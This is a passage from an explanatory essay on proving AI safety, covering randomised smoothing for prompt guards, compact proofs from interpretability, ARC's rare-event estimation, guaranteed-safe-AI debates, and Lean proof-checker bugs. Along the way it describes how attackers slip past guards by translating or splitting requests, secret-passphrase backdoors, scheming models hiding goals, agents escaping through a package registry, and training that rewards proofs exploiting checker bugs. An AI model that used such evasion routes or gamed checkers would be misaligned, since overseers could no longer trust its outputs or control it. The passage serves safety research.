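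None of these results shows that a complete language model avoids a particular unwanted reply for a whole region of prompts. BEAVER bounds the probability of unwanted replies from complete models, but only for one prompt at a time. ZonoGPT, a method published in September 2026, is designed for large GPT models, so the size record may soon be broken.

### Randomised smoothing

One method avoids most of these problems by not analysing the network at all. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The system's answer is then certain to stay the same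 if the input moves by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. $R$ is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof works because moving an input slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, a move of length $d$ reduces the top answer's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and raises the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. Setting these equal and solving for $d$ gives $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64, and at that distance both probabilities could be one half.

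If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 allows every number in a 32 by 32 colour image to change by about 3/255. VGGNet-16 takes larger images, with 150,528 numbers, so the same distance allows each number to change by less than 0.5/255.

The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so smoothing works for models that no verifier can handle. But the certificate covers only the smoothed system, which needs many runs per answer and is often less accurate because its network receives noisy inputs. The certificate is also statistical, because a tester has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which makes $R$ about $2.5\sigma$. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, $R$ is still only about $3.8\sigma$.

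Text needs a different kind of noise, because adding 0.1 to a word means nothing. A system could add noise to the numbers that represent the words, but there may be no other word within the certified distance. Other versions randomly hide, delete or replace words. Suppose a guard judges a 100-token prompt by looking at many copies that each show only ten random tokens, and calls 90% of the copies harmful. If an attacker replaces four tokens, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

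$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97} \approx 0.65.$$

So at most 35% of the copies can change their verdict, and at least 55% will still output "harmful". The guard's majority verdict is guaranteed to survive any four replacements, but not five. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this guarantee covers about $4 \times 10^{26}$ prompts, too many to test one by one.

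However, an attacker can change more than four tokens. Translating the request or putting it in a story changes nearly all of them, and the certificate covers only replacements, so it doesn't apply to an added sentence either. A guard that receives only a tenth of each prompt will also misjudge many ordinary prompts. And sometimes a small change should alter the answer. Changing one token can turn a question about a 10 mg dose into one about a fatal dose, and a system certified to treat both prompts alike must be wrong about one of them.

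### From small changes to harmful behaviour

A robustness certificate proves only that the answer stays the same near a certain input, so the answer may still be wrong. If a guard robustly classifies a request for a nerve agent recipe as harmless, a verifier could certify that mistake for every similar request. The certificate is useful only if someone has already checked the answer at the centre of the region. Covering all inputs this way would require checking the centre of every region. The guard's certificate covers $4 \times 10^{26}$ prompts, but there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

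Verifiers can prove that a network meets a requirement for every permitted input when the input is a few numbers and the requirement is a set of inequalities. One set of problems in the competition concerns networks with two to six inputs that certify the safety of simple control systems, such as balancing tasks. Each property has to hold for every system state within stated limits. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six.

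A verifier could also state exactly the requirement that a language model never produce the forbidden address. It could represent each position in the prompt by a region that contains all 100,000 tokens, then try to show that the model never gives the last token of the address the top score right after the rest of the address. With regions that large, the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything. Splitting the regions would lead back to 100,000 cases for each position.

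Even a perfect verifier couldn't prove the property, because it is almost certainly false. A user can type the address and ask the model to repeat it, and most models will. The developer could restrict the claim to prompts that don't contain the address, but a user could then supply it backwards, or in two halves with a request to join them. So even for one email address, the developer would have to decide which prompts the proof should cover before a verifier could start.

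## Does understanding a network's internals make guarantees cheaper?

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work from a network's weights and don't use any knowledge of what the network has learned to do. Someone who has that knowledge can sometimes write a much shorter proof. A few tests are enough for the shop's postage program because its code only compares each order with £50. A trained network may also contain simple structure that would shorten the checking. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for it by working out which algorithm the weights implement.

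### Proofs that use the learned algorithm

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to turn such findings into proofs. The researchers trained 151 small one-layer transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can still try all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

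Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument, written once, shows that a certain calculation $C$ on the weights $\theta$ never gives more than the network's true accuracy:

$$C(\theta) \;\le\; \Pr_x\left[f_\theta(x) = \max(x)\right] \quad \text{for all weights } \theta.$$

Running the calculation on one network's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The calculation could try every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very large number of operations, or it could always return zero, which is short but useless. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 calculations, most of them between these extremes.

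The shorter proofs rely on how the networks find the largest number. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever it attends to into its output. If the input is 5, 5, 5, 6, the 6 gets $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 5s combined. Attention takes an average, so a network that gets certain simple inputs right must also get mixtures of them right. For the input 9, 20, 41, 30, a proof only has to check inputs that end in 30, have 41 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, such as 9, 9, 41, 30. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

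Averaged over the 151 networks, four of the calculations gave these results:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Attention takes an average | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Larger numbers get more attention, with a correction for shared inputs | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

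The 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, but shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

Interval arithmetic is loose because it takes the worst case of each part of a network separately, which ignores the inputs that the parts share. The correction in the third row removes most of this error by moving the average effect of one part into another before taking the worst cases. This doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation, which is good evidence that knowing the right fact about a network can replace computation.

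Other results support this. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were tighter for networks that more consistently gave larger numbers more attention, although even in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they say, because they don't understand how the weights implement copying.

The guarantees are still weak for safety purposes. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would usually show, with 95% confidence, that one of these networks is over 99.5% accurate. The proof is certain, but it only establishes accuracy of at least 95.3%, so it doesn't rule out errors on nearly 800,000 inputs. Proving that a failure is rarer than one in a million would require a calculation that overestimates the failure rate by less than one in a million.

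### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple patterns and then allow for what the patterns leave out. Gross and colleagues found that these leftovers can make a proof useless even when each one is small. Attention scores in their networks come from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). One simple pattern fits the product very well, but computing the product takes work. They therefore tried fitting a pattern to each matrix separately and assuming that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

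To see why, take a simpler sum of 10,000 errors, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100 in absolute value, but if the signs are random, it is usually around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation, so better interpretability might not help. Researchers could understand every pattern in a network and still be unable to write a short proof, because the rest is noise. As with bound propagation, the problem should be worse in deeper networks.

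Later work has mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. In late 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Nobody appears to have written a compact proof for a general-purpose language model.

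### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, aims for a good estimate rather than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a "heuristic estimator", which treats quantities as independent unless given an argument that they are connected. Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they can't settle, such as how often prime numbers form certain patterns.

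The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a numerical example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of about $10^{-6}$. A few million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition. A heuristic estimate that treats the conditions as independent multiplies these probabilities to get $10^{-18}$, and at that rate, seeing one catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Without evidence about how the conditions are related, a proof could establish only that the probability of catastrophe is at most $10^{-6}$, because all three might always occur together. The heuristic estimate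 is much more informative, but it could be too low by a factor of a trillion. If someone discovers that the first two conditions always coincide, the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$.

If an estimate changes with each new argument, someone could also manipulate it by choosing which arguments to present. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe their main open problem as finding an estimator that accepts sound arguments of this kind but not spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

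The center also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they follow from the structure of the network and never assume that untried inputs resemble tried ones. Suppose a network accepts $2^n$ inputs, and the only available argument about its weights supports an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Extrapolating from that sample would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, which is almost 0. This counterintuitive behavior is meant to keep the estimator from being misled by a model that behaves well only when someone tests it. The drawback is that the estimator needs an explanation of the weights before it can confirm even an obvious regularity.

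### Rare outputs in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether a model's internals help to estimate probabilities that are too small to sample. Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, including English words and fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 tokens that were the model's top choice on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs, but the rates for the rarest tokens are rough because those tokens would appear only about four times. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the token even once.

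Two of the four methods use importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did, but they alter the inputs instead of the model. One adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time but accounts for the whole text, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values, or activations. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each set of final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and assumes they are independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once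 in 10,000 runs. The sample would contain about 6.6 extreme cases of each part, which combine into about 43 extreme pairs. Dividing 43 by 4.3 billion gives the correct probability, $10^{-8}$.

Importance sampling did best overall. The version that adjusts positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the other was better on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next. The bell curve method barely beat a baseline that guesses the same probability for every token, which Wu and Hilton used as a stand-in for plain sampling. The results somewhat overstate how well all four methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have.

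Two quantities can also be uncorrelated without being independent. A number drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes the decomposition's tendency to overestimate rare events to this difference. The paper's method moves a set of activations towards the failure in stages, without assuming that the two parts are independent. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate.

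Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse than importance sampling, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen result, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that result, $2^{-256}$. A model that misbehaves only on a secret passphrase could defeat a search in the same way. Their experiments are far from that case, since they cover single tokens, which a developer could block, and texts whose tokens are independent of each other.

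### Networks that have learned nothing

According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. In 2025 the center adopted what it calls the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same computation. If $\mu$ is a network's average output, $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs estimate it with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the output. In the simplest version of the conjecture, the estimate $G$ has to satisfy

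$$(G-\mu)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}$$

in about the time those runs would take. The full version asks many such questions about each network and averages the error, since otherwise the "explanation" could just contain the answer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for one class of networks. An MLP is a plain network of layered neurons without attention, and "random" means its weights are random numbers, as they are before training. The method resembles bound propagation, but it passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of guaranteed limits. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate that its average output is about 0.40 without running the network. The method also tracks cumulants,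 numbers that describe averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve.

For networks of a fixed depth with $n$ neurons per layer, the proof shows that the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling when $n$ is large and the required error is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for hardware.

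The results on rare events matter more for safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30% of their true value, using about as much computation as $N$ sampled runs.

But the theorem bounds the error averaged over networks with random weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network, which is the kind people deploy. Training can also create complicated dependencies that the method leaves out, and the center says the method would need some kind of "advice" about which ones to track.

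### How much of a large model can anyone explain?

Interpretability researchers understand some parts of large models, but explaining those parts doesn't guarantee how the whole model will behave. A compact proof must cover the worst values the unexplained parts could take, which can make the guarantee worthless. A heuristic estimator can treat those parts as noise and still produce an estimate, but the estimate will be wrong if they cause the dangerous behaviour.

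The evidence from very small networks is discouraging. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten weights, the center's researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, which closely matches its measured error rate. They think they more or less understand one with 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, they could describe what five of its 16 neurons do, but they couldn't use this to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. They would regard doing so as a major breakthrough, although a model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger.

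The Alignment Research Center replies that people don't need to understand the explanation. It could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can find it and use it. That removes the need for human understanding, but finding explanations automatically is still an unsolved problem. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms, which an outside evaluator who received only the finished weights couldn't do.

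Even a good explanation of a model's performance in training might omit the behaviour that matters. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming, in which a model hides its real goals until it can act on them, may contribute nothing to that performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

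If compact proofs scaled, a developer could be certain of a model's minimum average score on any precisely stated task and distribution of inputs. If the center's approach scaled, the developer could estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if no test had produced one, and train the model to lower that estimate. Someone would still have to define "catastrophe" and describe the inputs. The center is willing to learn about inputs from samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. This is reasonable for inputs from ordinary users but not for inputs from attackers. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive, including those from attackers. The estimator would then have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities.

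In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, the center's executive director describes GPT-5.6 as a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". He thinks good explanations of such models very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the center will find out within six to twelve months.

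## What would a proof of safety in the world have to assume?

If an AI controls a power grid, any harm happens in the grid, not in the AI's outputs. A proof that the AI is safe therefore needs a mathematical description of both the AI and the grid. Some prominent researchers want to build AI systems around such proofs. Their critics reply that nobody can describe the world well enough for the proofs to be very useful.

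### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving an AI system three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

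Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a water tank, and the specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. The world model assumes that the level rises by at most 0.1 metres a minute while the pump is on, that it doesn't rise while the pump is off, and that the level sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. A simple controller reads the sensor once a minute. If the reading is above 9.5 metres, the controller keeps the pump off for the next minute, and otherwise the AI decides. So the AI can run the pump only when the true level is at most 9.7 metres, which means the level is at most 9.8 metres a minute later. If the level starts at or below 9.8 metres, it never rises above that. This proof works for any AI, however large, because it depends only on the controller and the world model.

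Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact. The tank's model is conservative if the real pump never adds more than 0.08 metres a minute. But the model leaves out rain, which could make an open tank overflow even with the pump off.

They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the world model gives the sensor at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, and everything else works as described, the tank has at most that chance of overflowing in a year. An even weaker guarantee is an estimate that approaches a valid bound with more computation but may be too low when the computation stops. Ideally, public deliberation would set the acceptable level of risk.

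The case for this work is that tests give too little assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They suggest that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate is generous, since the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per million miles, and even this bound holds only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper uses bridges to show what theory can add. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the rate is now below 0.4% per decade.

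### What has to be written down

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper that co-author Sanjit Seshia wrote with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, lists the main obstacles. Engineers have to model the environment, specify what the system should do, and model a system that learns. They also need verification algorithms that are fast enough and ways to design systems to be correct from the start.

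Seshia and colleagues illustrate these obstacles with a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects something in its camera images. Nobody knows in advance how many other road users there will be or what they will do. If the world model lets them do anything physically possible, a crash is always possible, and no braking system can be proved safe. If the world model rules out some behavior, a real driver may still do it. A proof of safety may therefore need assumptions about the world that could turn out to be false.

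The specification is also a problem, because there is no formal definition of a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying what the whole car should do, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, and using that to work out what the network has to get right. This is sensible for a car, but a general-purpose assistant has no such simple requirement. A rule that it must never cause harm needs formal definitions of both "cause" and "harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither is easy to write, though theoretical proposals exist for both. They suggest using several specifications at once, or having a system learn a range of them.

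### The case against

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to prove things from. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that no bug in the lander's software would make the software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

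Dickson thinks biology is much harder still. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the Dalrymple paper, had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take roughly $10^{18}$ times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of one human brain, which suggests that mapping the whole brain would produce over a zettabyte (a billion terabytes).

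He doubts that AI will fix this soon. He expects it to help with finding proofs, but millions of hours of expert work haven't produced the models and measurements that the proofs would need, and he sees little reason to think that adding expert-level AI workers would. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone would have to take it apart to look for defects and hidden modifications, which a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

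A commenter on the post fairly objected that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the real one, which included machines that can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating anybody, just as a guard can search a reply for a forbidden address. But this narrower guarantee has the same gaps as the guard, because a customer could order a virus in pieces and join them, or design one that isn't on the list.

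Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool with about a million users, reaches a similar conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He disputes three reasons people give for promoting verification. One is the hope of verifying the weights themselves. He answers that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond the tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Another is the hope of verifying a system against a world model. He says someone would still have to show that the world model is accurate, and he would rather people spent the time studying specific threats.

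A simple inequality shows what moving the problem achieves. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ while the world behaves as the model describes, and that the world departs from the model with probability $\delta$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the guaranteed limit on risk is about 1%, and a better proof won't improve it. Moving the problem into $\delta$ is worthwhile when $\delta$ is easier to reduce than the original risk. An engineer can reduce it for the tank by adding a roof and a second sensor, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model of human biology or public opinion.

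The remaining reason is the hope that AI will write verified software for people to use instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the software but doubts it can replace the AI, because ordinary programs do worse at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. He also thinks a tool that only answers questions is an unstable stopping point, because a user can turn it into an agent with a short loop that asks for the best next action, carries it out and asks again.

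### What Omohundro defends

Omohundro says people have misread the proposal, and that he isn't claiming formal methods can guarantee every safety property someone might want. In the discussion of Dickson's post, he said he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from AI by designing software, hardware and cryptography that can be proven secure. The halting problem then doesn't matter, because engineers only need proofs about systems they designed to make those proofs possible.

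This is Omohundro's strongest reply, as another commenter's objection shows. The commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program won't send some innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of every database the program might reach. Omohundro's approach is to verify the database instead, because a proof that it withstands every possible series of requests needs no model of the AI. The approach fails when the target is a person, since nobody can redesign people so that no message will manipulate them.

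His reply about physics is less convincing. He argues that the fundamental laws are completely known for everyday conditions, away from black holes and extreme energies. Others in the discussion disputed this, but the stronger objection was that engineers can't calculate much from those laws. One commenter said that nobody could predict from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers use different approximations for each application. Omohundro pointed out that proofs don't always need a simulation. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring is constant, so its speed can never exceed a fixed limit, and proving this doesn't require calculating its path. The proof about the tank works the same way. But someone has to find a quantity like this for each system, and no one knows of one for an economy or an immune system.

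He also mentions that people trust some five million bridges because engineers have precise rules for safe designs. A computer could usefully check that an AI's design follows those rules, but that would be a proof only about the design. The rules are trustworthy because of a long record of bridges that stood, and few of the dangerous things an advanced AI might do have such a record.

The two sides end up disagreeing less than their titles suggest. Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points, accepts that verification's limited use so far is some evidence of serious difficulty, and calls the possibility of an AI hiding outside verified infrastructure "potentially huge". Dickson thinks code verification is worth developing for the software that runs power plants and water treatment, and expects proofs about simplified models to make self-driving cars safer. Hatfield-Dodds quite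 likes formal verification and wants it used as one method among several. They still disagree about how much safety verified infrastructure would provide and whether it could be ready in time.

### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, runs the largest public test of these ideas. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme began with £59 million and David Dalrymple as director. One part would build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Another would develop AI that could use these tools, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call for a single team to lead that work.

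ARIA cancelled the call shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected nobody. Frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. ARIA put more effort into the platform instead.

Dalrymple has since become more pessimistic about the original goal. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him telling The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time". He thinks the next best option is to control and mitigate the damage.

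Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and ARIA is moving towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove things about software and hardware in real use, from systems for containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA plans to turn the tools from the earlier work into open infrastructure, but they are still a long way from a guarantee about an AI acting in the physical world. The programme has moved to the area where Dickson and Omohundro agree that proofs are useful, and where the world model can be much simpler because it describes a chip or a program rather than a city.

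### What the proofs about seL4 and CompCert leave out

Even proofs about software depend on assumptions. The seL4 kernel controls a computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires in every case. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years.

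The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Engineers can sometimes prove such an assumption later. The seL4 team showed, for one family of processors, that the compiled program matches the C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. They can't prove that the physical chip behaves as assumed, which was Fetzer's point.

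CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the program it produces behaves as the original does, provided the original has a well-defined meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested it with randomly generated programs. In some cases it produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof was correct, but its description of the processor left out the 16-bit limit. (No harm came of it, because the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.)

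The seL4 and CompCert proofs do not cover what people do with the software. A payments program can be compiled correctly by CompCert, run on seL4, and still send money to the wrong account.

### Where the risk goes

Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after someone has proved a system safe: the program that checks the proof, the mathematical theory behind it, the definitions in the specification, and the match between the model and the deployed system.

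The theory is the least worrying of these. A theory that contradicts itself can prove anything, including that an unsafe program is safe. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt always remains. But a safety proof of this kind needs only consistency from the theory. Suppose a theory proved that a program never violates its specification, and the program did so on some input. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, so the theory could also prove that the violation happens, which would make it inconsistent. Kang and Kim add that all proofs in a theory share this one assumption, which logicians have studied for a century, whereas each new program needs its own safety claim.

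Errors in the definitions are more likely. A proof that the water stays below 10 metres is no use if the tank's rim is at 9.7 metres. The same problem exists in pure mathematics, where someone has to read a formal statement to check whether it states the theorem the mathematician meant. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue of formal proofs lists its own review status as unchecked.

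Only proofs about things that exist in the world depend on a match between model and system. Kang and Kim give the example of the package registry through which the agents reached Hugging Face. A proof based on the testers' mistaken picture of the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have got out. Attackers make this risk worse than natural hazards do, because they look for the places where a system differs from its model.

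### Bugs in the proof checker

The last assumption is that the proof checker is correct. Lean, one of the most widely used checkers, has a small core like Isabelle's, called the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a bug that let the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version, accept a false proof. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several such bugs in Lean 4. Each let them prove "False", a statement that is false by definition and from which anything follows.

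The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (22 July 2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did little damage, because an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrustworthy proofs, still worked.

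The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) say the kernel's bug also got past Comparator. Nanoda had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes Lean's developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

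Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove "False", which he had found with the company's internal models. The fixes came out in August with *Lean 4.33.1* (2026):

- The kernel sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. It also remembered earlier answers in a way that could change a later "no" to "yes", and a carefully built proof could exploit the difference.
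- If the kernel couldn't work out what kind of thing an expression was, it sometimes skipped a safety check when it should have rejected the expression. Nanoda made the same mistake.
- Lean counts how many times a program refers to each object in memory, using a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion references the counter wrapped round to zero, which could corrupt the memory that the kernel was using. An attacker needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

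According to the notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which used a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug was outside the kernel, but Lean still marked the nonsensical proof as checked.

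Bugs like these probably matter little to Lean's ordinary users, since an honest mathematician is very unlikely to hit one by accident. But when a developer trains an AI to produce proofs that pass the checker, training rewards any proof that passes, including one that exploits a bug, much as it rewarded calculator hacking. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such exploits. Openwall quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

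Using several checkers helps, but even separately written programs can share mistakes. Nanoda and the kernel shared one bug, and someone trying to fool both would deliberately search for a proof that exploits such a bug. Even so, it is far better for the risk to lie in a checker than in a neural network, because a checker is a small program with a precise job. People can find its bugs and fix them, sometimes within an hour, and then recheck every old proof.

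### Checking the output instead of the model

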